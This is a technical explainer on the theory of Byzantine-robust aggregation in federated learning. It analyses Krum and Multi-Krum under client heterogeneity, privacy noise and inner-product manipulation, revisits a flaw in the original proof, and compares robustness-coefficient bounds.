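An attacker can exploit a short gradient. Li and colleagues describe inner product manipulation, an attack in which the Byzantine clients all send a negative multiple of the honest average. Suppose 20 clients train a large model, and the gradient g is half as long as the noise, which has typical length σ. Four attackers each send −½g. Because the model is large, squared distances stay close to their expected values. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2σ², while the squared distance from an attacker's update to each honest one is about σ² + ‖1.5g‖² = 1.56σ².

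Each score covers 14 neighbours. An attacker's neighbours are its three accomplices, at distance zero, and 11 honest clients, which gives a score of about 17σ². An honest client's neighbours are the four attackers and ten honest clients, which gives a score of about 26σ². Krum selects the attackers' update, −½g, because it has the lower score, and the server takes a step that raises the loss. The attack works because honest updates are so scattered that a point near the middle is closer to all of them than they are to each other.

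The same calculation shows that the attack stops working when the gradient is longer than about 0.83σ. The theorem's guarantee applies only from 9.5σ, so between those lengths Krum has no guarantee, although this particular attack fails.

Privacy noise makes it impossible to meet the condition everywhere. Differential privacy requires that what a client sends look almost the same if one example in its data changes. Clients usually achieve this by adding Gaussian noise to every parameter of their update. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d parameters increases σ² by ds². In a model with a million parameters, a standard deviation of only 0.001 gives a noise vector of length about 1.

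Guerraoui and colleagues study a general form of the condition η·σ < ‖g‖, in which each rule has its own multiplier in place of η. They call it the only verifiable condition known to guarantee (α, f)-resilience, since checking the definition directly would require knowing what the attackers will send. They prove that no aggregation rule can meet it once clients add privacy noise, because a smooth loss has arbitrarily short nonzero gradients near a minimum, while the noise variance never drops below ds².

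Their theorem with the floor φ still applies, but privacy limits how low the floor can be. They show that φ² must be at least proportional to

d · ln(1/δ) / (b · m · ε)

where b is the batch size, m is the number of examples in the data that the clients share, and ε and δ are the privacy settings, with smaller values meaning stricter privacy. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs batches ten times as large to keep the same floor. In a note added to the paper, Guerraoui and colleagues call (α, f)-resilience a restrictive model and refer readers to a later analysis based on a more general definition.

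### The selected client is not a fixed client

The mistake in the proof's first line is an example of a problem that Karimireddy and colleagues identified while proving their own results about Krum. The noise in a client's update has variance σ² if the client is chosen in advance. Krum chooses its client after seeing the updates, so the choice depends on the noise, and the bound for a fixed client doesn't apply. In a footnote, they write that this issue was "incorrectly overlooked in the original analysis" of Krum.

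For example, suppose each of m clients independently sends a vector of length √m with probability 1/m, and zero otherwise. Any one client's update has an average squared length of 1, but with a probability of at least 63%, at least one client sends the long vector, whose squared length is m. A bound for a fixed client can therefore be too small by a factor of about m when the client is chosen based on the data.

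The footnote doesn't point to a particular line of the 2017 proof. In the preprint, most steps are sound because the proof adds up the bounds for every client that might win, which is why η² contains the factor n−f. The first line fails because it replaces g with the average a of the winner's honest neighbours. Each honest update has mean g, but the winner's neighbours are a selected group, so their average can have a different mean.

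The first line fails, for example, when 16 honest clients each send 100 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1, and four attackers send 100. The true gradient g is 101 and σ is 3, so η·σ is about 29 and the noise condition holds comfortably. In more than 99% of rounds, Krum returns 100, and the honest neighbours of that value are all 100 too. The left side of the line is then (100 − 101)² = 1, while the right side is almost zero, so the inequality is false.

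The theorem's conclusion is still true in this example, because the expected output is 1 away from g and the theorem allows 29. It can also be saved in general. The distance from Krum's expected output to g is at most its distance to the mean of a, which the rest of the proof bounds by η·σ, plus the distance from the mean of a to g. Since a averages at least n−2f−2 honest updates, its squared distance to g is at most the total for all n−f honest updates divided by n−2f−2. That adds a second term to the factor:

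η(n, f) + √( (n−f) / (n−2f−2) )

For 20 clients and f = 4, the factor rises from 9.5 to 10.8. The gap is an error, but it has only a small effect on the result. The convergence theorem still holds with the larger factor in its noise condition, and the proof of condition (ii) needs no change.

The preprint's guarantee for the iterated version of Multi-Krum has a similar weakness. Its proof is a sketch that reapplies the result for Krum each time the server removes a winner. That result requires the honest updates to be independent and from one distribution, but the updates left after a removal no longer meet this requirement, because the server chose which one to remove by its position. The sketch would need a repair at every stage. Blanchard and colleagues left the one-pass version as an open problem.

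None of the three reviews NeurIPS published mentions the gap. One reviewer praised the paper's "rigorous theoretical argumentations", and another wrote that they had not verified the analysis.

Karimireddy and colleagues wrote a new proof rather than repairing the old one. It covers Krum combined with bucketing, which averages updates in random groups before Krum runs, and it requires that fewer than a quarter of the clients be Byzantine.

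### Where the proof needs identical data

The definition of resilience already assumes identical data, because it compares the output with a single vector g that every honest client estimates. If clients' data differ, each honest client instead estimates its own population gradient, and the natural target is the average of these gradients.

The proof also takes the expected squared distance between two honest updates to be 2σ², and every term in η² is a multiple of that number. When clients' data differ, this distance also includes the squared gap between the two clients' population gradients. The argument about Byzantine winners still works in that an attacker must stay about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other, but the attacker has more room when the honest updates are far apart.

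Replacing g with the average of the winner's neighbours also does more harm when clients' data differ. The neighbours may be the clients with data most like the winner's, and their average can remain different from the overall average even without noise. When all clients have the same data, selection can shift the neighbours' average only through noise, and larger batches reduce the shift.

Larger batches therefore no longer make the condition hold, because they don't reduce the differences between clients. In the example with Brussels, Greifswald and Prague, the average gradient is zero at a guess of 52.9, but none of the three hospitals' gradients is zero there, so a rule that must return one of them cannot return zero.

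## What the distances measure: differences between clients and sampling noise

Krum selects a client using only the squared distances between updates. For two honest clients, the expected squared distance is the sum of a term due to the difference between their data and a term due to sampling noise.

### Splitting one distance

Write μᵢ for client i's population gradient at the current model and eᵢ for its sampling error, so that gᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ. The error averages to zero over the random choice of batch. Its expected squared length is σᵢ², client i's own sampling variance, and σ² is an upper bound on these variances across clients. The difference between two honest updates is

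gᵢ − gⱼ = (μᵢ − μⱼ) + eᵢ − eⱼ

and its squared length is

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖eᵢ‖² + ‖eⱼ‖² + 2⟨μᵢ − μⱼ, eᵢ⟩ − 2⟨μᵢ − μⱼ, eⱼ⟩ − 2⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩

The three inner products are the cross terms, and each has an expected value of zero. The vector μᵢ − μⱼ doesn't depend on which batches the clients draw, so its inner product with an error is a fixed weighted sum of the error's coordinates, each of which averages to zero. The term ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ vanishes because the clients draw their batches independently. In each coordinate, the expected product of two independent errors is the product of their averages, which is zero times zero. What remains is

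E‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²

If the clients have identical data, the first term is zero and the rest is the 2σ² that Blanchard and colleagues used.

In the test-score example, the mean scores in Brussels and Prague are 10.9 points apart, so the squared gap between the two hospitals' gradients is about 119. Suppose scores vary as much in both places as they do in Greifswald. With batches of one patient, the expected squared distance is 119 + 468 = 587, mostly from sampling noise. With batches of ten it is 119 + 47 = 166, and with batches of a hundred it is about 124, nearly all from the gap.

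The formula has an extra term when the clients' stored data are a random sample, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* assumes. Brussels has only 96 patients, so if their scores have a standard deviation of 15.3, their average has a variance of 234/96 ≈ 2.4 around the mean of the population they come from. Using all 96 patients in every round removes the batch noise but not this error, which is the same in every round and so looks to the server like a real difference between hospitals.

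Some papers, including *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020), measure noise only within the stored data. That paper's bound on the noise falls as batches grow, but it stays above zero even when a batch contains every stored example and so has no sampling noise.

### Averaging over all pairs

G² bounds how far the honest clients' population gradients lie from their average, μ̄. To connect it to pairwise distances, write μᵢ − μⱼ as (μᵢ − μ̄) − (μⱼ − μ̄), take the squared length and average over all h² ordered pairs of honest clients, counting each client's pairing with itself. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from μ̄ add up to zero, which leaves

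(1/h²) · Σᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² = 2 · (1/h) · Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² ≤ 2G²

The squared gaps between the three hospitals are 13.7, 51.8 and 118.8. Each appears twice among the nine ordered pairs, and the three pairs that match a hospital with itself contribute zero, so the average is 41, twice the G² of 20.5.

Adding the noise gives an average expected squared distance of at most 2G² + 2σ²(h−1)/h. The factor (h−1)/h appears because the average includes each client's distance to itself, which contains no noise. Without these self-pairs, the bound becomes 2G²h/(h−1) + 2σ². With many clients, both bounds are close to 2G² + 2σ².

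Because G² bounds only an average, one client can still differ greatly from the rest. Among 100 honest clients, one may lie almost 10G from the average if the other 99 agree with one another. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* avoids this with a stronger assumption, which limits how far each client's gradient may lie from the average.

Bareilles and colleagues prove a matching identity that involves no probability. Take any two finite sets of vectors, A with a members and B with b members. Write x̄ for a set's mean and V for its variance, the average squared distance of its members from that mean. Then

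(1/ab) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖x̄_A − x̄_B‖² + V_A + V_B

where the sum pairs every xᵢ in A with every xⱼ in B. The set means take the place of the population gradients and the set variances take the place of the sampling variances. The proof splits each difference xᵢ − xⱼ into the step from xⱼ to its set's mean, the step between the two means and the step from the other mean to xᵢ. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a set's own mean add up to zero. The identity needs no assumption of independence, so it also holds for the updates that a server actually receives, including any from attackers.

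When A and B are the same set, the identity implies that a set's variance is half the average squared distance between its members, again counting self-pairs. Bareilles and colleagues use this to bound the lowest Krum score. In their variant, an update's score is its average squared distance to the n−f nearest updates, so it is at most the average squared distance to any n−f honest updates. Averaging the scores over n−f honest updates then shows that the lowest score is at most twice the variance of the honest updates, whatever the attackers send.

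*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* gives a looser bound on the average distance. It writes dσ² for the variance from drawing a client's dataset and bounds the noise in the distance between two clients by 4dσ², while independent errors would give 2dσ². The factor of four comes from the inequality ‖a − b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², which holds even if the two errors are correlated, so the bound could be useful if two hospitals shared patients. But the same proof uses independence for batch noise, so the larger factor was probably not deliberate.

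The difference affects the paper's main theorem. With 200 clients and 80 attackers, the largest share of attackers in the paper's experiments, the variance of the dataset draw has a weight of 5.3 in one of the theorem's constants. The tighter factor would reduce this weight to 3.3. The published bound is correct but larger than necessary.

### An approximate Krum score

A Krum score adds up n−f−2 squared distances. Suppose that client i's neighbours are a fixed set Nᵢ of honest clients. Applying the formula for one distance to each neighbour gives

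E s(i) ≈ Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + (n−f−2) · σᵢ² + Σ σⱼ²

with both sums running over the neighbours j in Nᵢ.

Krum tends to select a client near the centre of the largest group, because the gaps between population gradients are smallest for a client with many others like it. A client needs n−f−2 similar clients to keep its score low, and if its group is small, some of the n−f−2 clients used to compute its score must come from other groups.

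The noise terms give lower scores to clients with less noise. A client's own variance counts once for every neighbour, so it has as much weight in the score as all its neighbours' variances combined. Suppose there are ten honest clients and f = 2, so each score covers six neighbours. Nine clients have variance σ², and the tenth uses batches ten times as large, so its variance is 0.1σ². If all ten have the same population gradient, the tenth client's expected score is 6 × 0.1σ² + 6σ² = 6.6σ². Each of the others has an expected score of 11.1σ², so Krum picks the tenth.

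Krum can also select the tenth client when its data differ from the others'. If its population gradient lies a distance Δ from the one the others share, its expected score remains the lowest as long as Δ² is below 0.9σ², or Δ is below about 0.95σ. Inner product manipulation works for the same reason. An update with little noise can be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

A client's updates can have low noise because its batches are large or because its data are uniform. If a hospital treats only one kind of patient, its examples produce similar gradients, so its σᵢ² is small, which lowers its score. Its population gradient may also be far from everyone else's, which raises its score. Depending on the sizes of the gap and the noise, Krum may select the least representative hospital because its updates vary little.

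### Two groups of clients

Suppose again that n = 10 and f = 2, and that all ten clients are honest. Six have the same population gradient, and the other four share a different one at distance D from the first. Each client's gradient estimate has sampling variance σ².

A client in the group of six has five neighbours in its own group, each at an expected squared distance of 2σ². Its sixth neighbour comes from the other group, at an expected squared distance of 2σ² + D², so the expected total is 12σ² + D². A client in the group of four has three neighbours in its own group and three from the other, for an expected total of 12σ² + 3D².

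Krum therefore tends to select one of the six. The honest average lies 40% of the way from the majority's gradient to the minority's, so the selected client's population gradient misses it by 0.4D. The heterogeneity is

G² = 0.6 × (0.4D)² + 0.4 × (0.6D)² = 0.24D²

Larger batches reduce σ² but do not change D. The table starts from a case where D equals σ at a batch size of ten.

| Batch size | σ² | Expected score, group of six | Expected score, group of four | Distance of the majority's gradient from the honest average |
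|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | D² | 13D² | 15D² | 0.4D |
| 100 | 0.1D² | 2.2D² | 4.2D² | 0.4D |
| 1,000 | 0.01D² | 1.12D² | 3.12D² | 0.4D |

At a batch size of ten, the scores of majority and minority clients differ by about 15%, so in a small model random variation may sometimes cause a minority client to be selected. At a batch size of a thousand, a minority client's score is almost three times as high as a majority client's, and it has practically no chance of being selected. Larger batches therefore make the biased choice more certain. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that larger batches don't make the gradients of clients with different data more alike.

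*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models across clients, proves that the expected squared distance between a randomly chosen client's batch gradient and the average gradient is at most the sampling variance plus the heterogeneity. The proof uses the same method of splitting the difference into noise and gap. In the two-group example, this bound is σ² + 0.24D², while Krum's error is roughly σ² + 0.16D², so Krum does slightly better than a random pick in any single round.

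Over many rounds, Krum does worse than picking a client at random. The random pick misses by 0.4D in one direction in six rounds out of ten and by 0.6D in the opposite direction in the other four, so its errors cancel on average. Krum's error points the same way every time. If Krum always selects from the majority, training settles where the majority's gradient is zero, and the other four clients have no influence. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a selection rule must choose honest clients and choose each of them about equally often. A random pick chooses all clients equally often but gives no protection against attackers.

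Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *SpectralKrum* that honest clients with different data can form several clusters and that Krum may oscillate between them. This can happen when the clusters are about equal in size, or when there is enough noise to blur the difference in scores. The server's steps then vary more from round to round, but their average may be closer to the honest average than if Krum always chose the majority.

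Unequal noise can reverse the outcome. Suppose D = σ and the four minority clients use batches ten times as large as the majority's. A minority client's expected score is then 6.9σ², against 12.1σ² for a majority client, so Krum selects a minority client and the miss grows to 0.6D. With this ratio of batch sizes, minority clients have the lower expected score until D exceeds about 1.9σ.

Now suppose all ten clients increase their batch sizes tenfold. The scores become 3.39σ² for the minority and 2.11σ² for the majority, where σ² is still the majority's original variance. The majority again has the lower score, although no client's data have changed.

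### How far to trust the approximation

The approximate formula treats the neighbours as fixed, but Krum picks the nearest ones after seeing the updates, so the real scores are lower. The error is large for a model with one parameter. For example, if ten clients with identical data send normally distributed updates, and we assume these sit at the average positions of ten sorted draws, the lowest score with f = 2 is about 2σ², while the formula gives 12σ² for every client. Central updates also score much lower than outer ones, which the formula leaves out because it doesn't depend on an update's position.

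If the noise is normally distributed with total variance σ², spread evenly over d parameters, the squared distance between two updates with the same population gradient has a mean of 2σ² and a standard deviation of 2σ²·√(2/d). The distances therefore become more nearly equal as the model grows, an effect called distance concentration. For a million parameters, the standard deviation is only about 0.003σ². Choosing the nearest neighbours then makes little difference, since none is much nearer than the others.

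Concentration makes even small gaps between clients visible in the distances. In the two-group example, suppose D is a fifth of σ. The gap adds 0.04σ² to the squared distance between clients from different groups, more than ten times the standard deviation of that squared distance. The scores of the two groups differ by 0.08σ², while a single client's score varies randomly by about 0.01σ². Krum would select a majority client in practically every round, even though the noise in each update is five times as long as the gap. In a large model, the bias toward the majority can therefore be nearly certain even with small batches.

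Gradient noise in real models isn't spread evenly across directions, so distances vary more than in this calculation. If most of the noise lies in a few hundred directions, the distances vary about as much as they would in a model with a few hundred parameters.

Tripathi and colleagues try to avoid concentration by comparing updates in a much smaller space. Their server keeps its last 50 aggregated updates, finds the 20 to 100 directions in which these vary most, and applies Krum's scoring to the clients' updates projected onto those directions. If the noise were spread evenly across all directions, keeping 100 out of a million would cut its contribution to a squared distance by a factor of 10,000. Client differences along the retained directions would remain, so the projection would affect the scores much as enormous batches would. The directions come from updates that the server has already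 accepted, so they may miss much of what distinguishes the minority if earlier rounds favoured a majority.

### What repeated rounds can reveal

In a single round the server receives only one vector from each client, so it can't separate the difference between clients from sampling noise. Two updates at a squared distance of 166 may come from Brussels and Prague with batches of ten, or from two hospitals with identical patients whose batch gradients have a variance of 83 each.

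Repeated rounds can separate the two because the noise is redrawn each time while the gap persists. Suppose the model changes little between rounds s and t, so that the population gradients stay about the same. The inner product of the two differences then has the expected value

E⟨gᵢˢ − gⱼˢ, gᵢᵗ − gⱼᵗ⟩ = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

since the errors in different rounds are independent. For Brussels and Prague this averages 119, and subtracting it from the average squared distance of 166 leaves the 47 that comes from noise. One pair of rounds gives only a rough estimate, so the server would need to average over many. A simpler approach is to average each client's updates over T rounds, which divides the noise variance by T and leaves the gap. Clients can do much the same themselves by sending a running average of their gradients, called momentum.

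The estimate depends on the gap staying constant. In the test-score example it does, because the guess cancels when one hospital's gradient is subtracted from another's. In a neural network, the population gradients change as the model's parameters change, so an average over a long period mixes gradients from different stages of training.

Even a perfect estimate of the gap wouldn't show whether it comes from unusual patients or from an attacker that sends a consistent bias.

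### Several local training steps

When clients take K training steps before reporting back, each update is the total change in a client's model. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that this update is roughly an average of K batch gradients, apart from a scaling factor. The noise variance therefore falls to about σ²/K while the differences between clients remain, so more local steps affect Krum's distances much as larger batches do.

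In the test-score model, suppose Brussels and Prague start from the same guess and use a step size of 0.1 and batches of ten. After one step, the expected squared distance between their updates is 1.66, of which 1.19 (72%) comes from the gap between their mean scores and 0.47 from sampling noise. After ten steps, the gap contributes 50.4 and the noise 2.2, so the gap's share is 96%. With many more steps, each hospital's guess would end up near its own mean score, and the updates would differ by almost the full 10.9 points.

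Local steps also cause drift. As the clients' models move apart, each client computes its later gradients at a different point from the others, so the clients are no longer all measuring the slope at the same model. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) bounds the average squared distance between the clients' models during K local steps of size γ. The bound is at most

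3Kγ²σ² + 6K²γ²G²

The noise part grows in proportion to K and the part from client differences in proportion to K², so the differences dominate when K is large. Both parts contain γ², so a smaller step size limits the drift, which is how Allouah and colleagues control it in their analysis of local steps.

Clients that hold different amounts of data can also take different numbers of steps. If every hospital makes one pass through its patients in batches of ten, Brussels takes about 10 steps and Prague about 92. Suppose the two had the same mean score and the starting guess was 10 points too low. With a step size of 0.01, Brussels would raise the guess by about 1.0 point and Prague by about 6.0, so their updates would be about 5 points apart. Krum would treat this gap like any other difference between clients, and could pass over a hospital simply because it had taken more steps.

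## Worst-case error bounds that allow clients to differ

Blanchard and colleagues compared Krum's output with the one gradient that all honest clients were estimating. When clients' data differ, no such gradient exists. Later proofs instead treat the n updates as a fixed list of vectors, whatever produced them. They compare the rule's output with the average of the honest updates and measure the error relative to the spread of those updates. The proofs account for differences between clients and sampling noise only at the end, as two causes of that spread.

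### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues introduced the definition behind these proofs in *Fixing by Mixing*. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n−f of them, which stands for the honest clients. Let x̄ be the group's average and V its variance, the average squared distance of its members from x̄. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · V

for every choice of the vectors and every choice of S. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller one means a better guarantee.

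The inequality has to hold for every group S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. It also has to hold for every list of vectors, so the honest updates may be noisy, correlated or based on completely different data. If all honest clients send the same vector, V is zero and the rule must return that vector.

In the earlier example with f = 1, seven clients sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 10. If the last client is the attacker, the honest average is 1.07 and V is 0.039. The plain average, 2.34, has a squared error about 42 times V, and this ratio grows without limit as the attacker sends larger numbers, so averaging has no finite κ. Krum, in the variant that counts one more neighbour, returns 1.1, with a squared error of 0.03 times V. But the server doesn't know which client is the attacker. If it is the one that sent 0.8, then S includes the client that sent 10, and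 Krum's ratio is 0.2, the highest for any choice of S on this list.

A rule that is (f, 6)-robust is also (f, 7)-robust, so a published κ depends on the proof as well as on the rule. Bareilles and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining κ\* as the smallest κ that works:

κ\*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / V

The supremum, or least upper bound, is over all lists of vectors and all groups S, except those where the numerator and denominator are both zero. Any proof that a rule is (f, κ)-robust gives an upper bound on κ\*, and the value of the fraction for any particular list and group gives a lower bound.

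The variance in the definition replaced a cruder measure of spread, the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two honest updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounds the error by λ times the diameter. For Krum\*, the variant that counts one more neighbour, λ = 1 + √((n−f)/(n−2f)), which is 2.06 for 100 clients and f = 10. A single unusual client can make the diameter large. If 89 of 90 honest clients send the same update and the other's is a distance D away, the diameter is D, but the square root of V is only about 0.1D. The diameter bound is then 2.06D, while the variance bound derived below is 0.27D.

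### Krum's bound in three steps

Bareilles and colleagues and *Fixing by Mixing* also analyse the variant with the extra neighbour. Let s(x) be the average squared distance from x to its n−f nearest updates, including x itself, and let x\* be the update Krum selects.

The proof starts from the earlier result that the honest clients' scores average at most 2V. The selected update has the lowest score, so s(x\*) ≤ 2V.

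The neighbourhood of x\* and the honest group each contain n−f of the n updates, so at least (n−f) + (n−f) − n = n−2f of the updates in the neighbourhood are honest.

Finally, the proof uses these shared updates to connect x\* to the honest average. For any honest neighbour xⱼ,

x\* − x̄ = (x\* − xⱼ) + (xⱼ − x̄)

Young's inequality states that ‖a + b‖² ≤ (1+α)‖a‖² + (1+1/α)‖b‖² for every positive number α. The proof applies it to each honest neighbour and averages the results. The squared distances from x\* to its honest neighbours add up to at most (n−f) · s(x\*), which is at most 2(n−f)V. The squared distances from those neighbours to x̄ add up to at most (n−f)V. Dividing both totals by the number of honest neighbours, which is at least n−2f, gives

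‖x\* − x̄‖² ≤ (n−f)/(n−2f) · [ 2(1+α) + (1+1/α) ] · V

With α = 1 the bracket is 6, which gives the 2023 coefficient in *Fixing by Mixing*:

κ = 6(n−f)/(n−2f)

The bracket is smallest at α = 1/√2, where it equals (√2+1)² ≈ 5.83. That gives the 2026 coefficient of Bareilles and colleagues:

κ = (√2+1)² · (n−f)/(n−2f)

For 100 clients and f = 10, the two coefficients are 6.75 and 6.56. The improvement is about 3% for any n and f.

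The argument holds whether the selected update came from an honest client or an attacker. An attacker's update can be selected only if its score is low, and a low score means it lies near at least n−2f honest updates. The fraction (n−f)/(n−2f) grows as this guaranteed number of honest neighbours shrinks. With 100 clients and f = 49, only two are guaranteed, and the 2026 coefficient is about 149.

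The same steps work for the original rule, whose scores cover n−f−2 other updates. With the selected update included, the neighbourhood has n−f−1 members, of which at least n−2f−1 are honest, so n−2f−1 replaces n−2f in the denominator. The coefficient rises from 6.56 to 6.64 for 100 clients and f = 10, and from 7.8 to 11.7 for five clients and f = 1. Software that uses the original count, such as Flower, therefore also has a guarantee, but it is noticeably weaker in small groups.

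### The bound for Multi-Krum

Krum's coefficient also holds for Multi-Krum when m is at most n−f. The m updates that Multi-Krum selects still have an average score of at most 2V, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors.

Bareilles and colleagues add a second bound that improves as m grows. They split the selected updates into those from honest clients and those from attackers, of which there are at most f, and bound the two parts separately. The full result for m ≤ n−f is

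κ\* ≤ (n−f)/(n−2f) · min{ (√2+1)², ( √((n−2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )² }

With 100 clients and f = 10, the coefficient stays at 6.56 until m reaches 39. It then falls to 4.95 at m = 50 and to 2.62 at m = 90, the largest m the theorem allows. When attackers are rarer, the coefficient starts to fall at a smaller m, which approaches about 17% of the clients.

Bareilles and colleagues give the first explicit bound on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient, κ. They describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already given a diameter guarantee for Multi-Krum\*. That guarantee implies a finite κ, because the squared diameter is at most 2(n−f)V. The implied κ is poor, since it grows with the number of clients. For Krum\* with 100 clients and f = 10, it is about 760.

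The 2026 bound is still loose. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum returns the exact average, so its error is 0, but the bound is 1. The bound is never less than 1, however few attackers there are.

This slack comes from the part of the proof about honest updates. The proof bounds their combined deviation from x̄ as if all the deviations could point the same way. But the deviations of the whole honest group add up to zero. The total for the selected honest clients is therefore minus the total for the honest clients that the server left out, and when m = n−f there are at most f of those. Using this fact, and leaving the part about attackers unchanged, gives

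κ\* ≤ ( √(f/(n−f)) + √(f/(n−2f)) · (√2 + √(f/(n−f))) )²

for m = n−f. This bound is zero when f = 0, and 0.90 for 100 clients and f = 10. When f is small relative to n, it is close to 5.83f/n, so the guarantee improves in proportion as the share of attackers falls.

The table compares upper bounds on the robustness coefficient for 100 clients. The bounds for the two medians and the trimmed mean come from *Fixing by Mixing*. The trimmed mean here drops the f largest and f smallest values.

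| Rule | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| Krum, 2026 bound | 5.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n−f, 2026 bound | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n−f, tightened bound | 0.06 | 0.90 | 6.0 |

A lower coefficient means a better guarantee but not necessarily a better rule, since some of the proofs may be looser than others. Krum's coefficient barely improves as attackers become rarer, at least partly because Krum returns a single update, which can lie far from the average even when every client is honest. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n−2f), which is 0.125 for f = 10.

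### Adding client differences and sampling noise

The earlier decomposition of distances also bounds the expected variance of the honest updates, which is half their average squared distance. With h = n−f honest clients,

E V ≤ G² + σ²(h−1)/h

and the expected squared distance between Krum's output and the honest average is at most κ(G² + σ²). Larger batches shrink the second term but can't push the bound below κG². With the three hospitals' G² of 20.5 and batches of ten patients, the sum G² + σ² is about 44. With batches of a thousand it is about 20.7.

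When all clients have the same data, G² is zero and the new bound can be compared directly with the 2017 one. The 2017 theorem measures the distance to the true gradient g, so the comparison must also include the distance from the honest average to g, whose expected square is σ²/h. With 20 clients and f = 4, the original rule has a coefficient of 8.5. The root-mean-square distance is then at most 2.82σ from Krum's output to the honest average, and 0.25σ from the honest average to g. The total is at most 3.07σ, or a squared error of about 9σ², compared with the 91σ² that Blanchard and colleagues proved.

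| Clients n | Tolerated f | 2017 bound on the squared error | New bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 91σ² | 9.4σ² |
| 20 | 8 | 810σ² | 24σ² |
| 100 | 4 | 230σ² | 6.6σ² |
| 100 | 20 | 1,300σ² | 8.4σ² |
| 100 | 48 | 120,000σ² | 100σ² |

The new bound also lets clients use much smaller batches. If the noise in one example's gradient is as large as the true gradient, 100 clients with f = 20 need batches of about 1,300 to meet the 2017 condition, but batches of nine are enough under the new bound.

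The new bound limits the average squared error of Krum's output itself, while the 2017 bound limits only the error of its expected output.

The new proof also avoids the gap that Karimireddy and colleagues found in the original analysis. Its three-step argument holds for any vectors the clients send, whichever one the rule selects. The proof takes an expectation only after those steps, and applies it to the variance of the whole honest group, whose membership doesn't depend on the noise.

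### From one round to a training run

*Fixing by Mixing* also includes a bound for a whole training run in which each honest client computes its gradient on all its stored data, so there is no sampling noise. Let f(x) be the honest clients' average loss. Assume that it is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. The server uses a step size of 1/L for T rounds and returns the model x̂ at which the aggregated update was shortest. The theorem is

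‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (f(x₀) − f\*) / T

where f(x₀) is the initial loss and f\* the lowest possible one. The second term vanishes as training continues, while the first remains. If clients have identical data, G² is zero and the gradient shrinks to zero despite the attackers.

The proof relies on what happens in one round. For a smooth loss and a step size of 1/L,

f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ) ≤ ( ‖error‖² − ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ) / 2L

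where the error is the difference between the aggregated update and ∇f(xₜ). Its squared length is at most κG², so the loss falls in every round in which the gradient is longer than √κ · G. Since the total fall can't exceed f(x₀) − f\*, adding up the rounds shows that the squared gradient length, averaged over the run, is at most

κG² + 2L · (f(x₀) − f\*) / T

The 4κG² version adds a step that wrongly treats the length of the gradient at x̂ as equal to the length of the aggregated update there. The two can differ by up to √κ · G, and allowing for this raises the limit to 9κG². The bound on the run's average is unaffected, so a server that returns the model from a randomly chosen round gets the better bound of κG² in expectation.

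For Krum, κG² can be a weak bound. Suppose 20 hospitals, 16 of them honest, train the model that guesses a typical test score, and the honest hospitals differ as much as Brussels, Greifswald and Prague do. With f = 4, the 2026 coefficient is 7.8, so κG² is about 159. This limits the damage, but the guess may still be 12.6 points from the honest average, almost three times as far as an honest hospital's mean score typically is (4.5 points).

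*Fixing by Mixing* extends the theorem to random batches by having each honest client send its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1−β) · gₜ

With β = 0.9, the noise variance in mₜ is about a nineteenth of σ². The theorem uses smaller steps and a β closer to 1 for longer runs, so the effect of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The remaining expected error is at most 36κG².

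### When differences grow with the gradient

All these bounds assume that a single number, G², bounds how much clients differ at every possible model. The assumption holds in the test-score problem but fails for ordinary linear regression. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two clients that hold one example each. The model predicts θ times the input, and the loss is half the squared error. The first client has input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is θ. The second has input 0 and target 1, so its gradient is always 0. The two gradients average θ/2, and their mean squared distance from that average is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

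A weaker assumption lets the differences grow with the average gradient:

(1/h) · Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

The two-client example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1. The old assumption is the case B = 0. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues derive possible values for both constants. G² is twice the mean squared length of the honest clients' gradients at the best model, and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the clients and μ measures how steeply the average loss rises away from its minimum.

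Under this assumption, training can fail with fewer attackers. The breakdown point is the share of Byzantine clients at which no algorithm can guarantee a useful model. It is one half when B = 0, but Allouah and colleagues prove that in general it is

1 / (2 + B²)

or a third for B² = 1 and a quarter for B² = 2.

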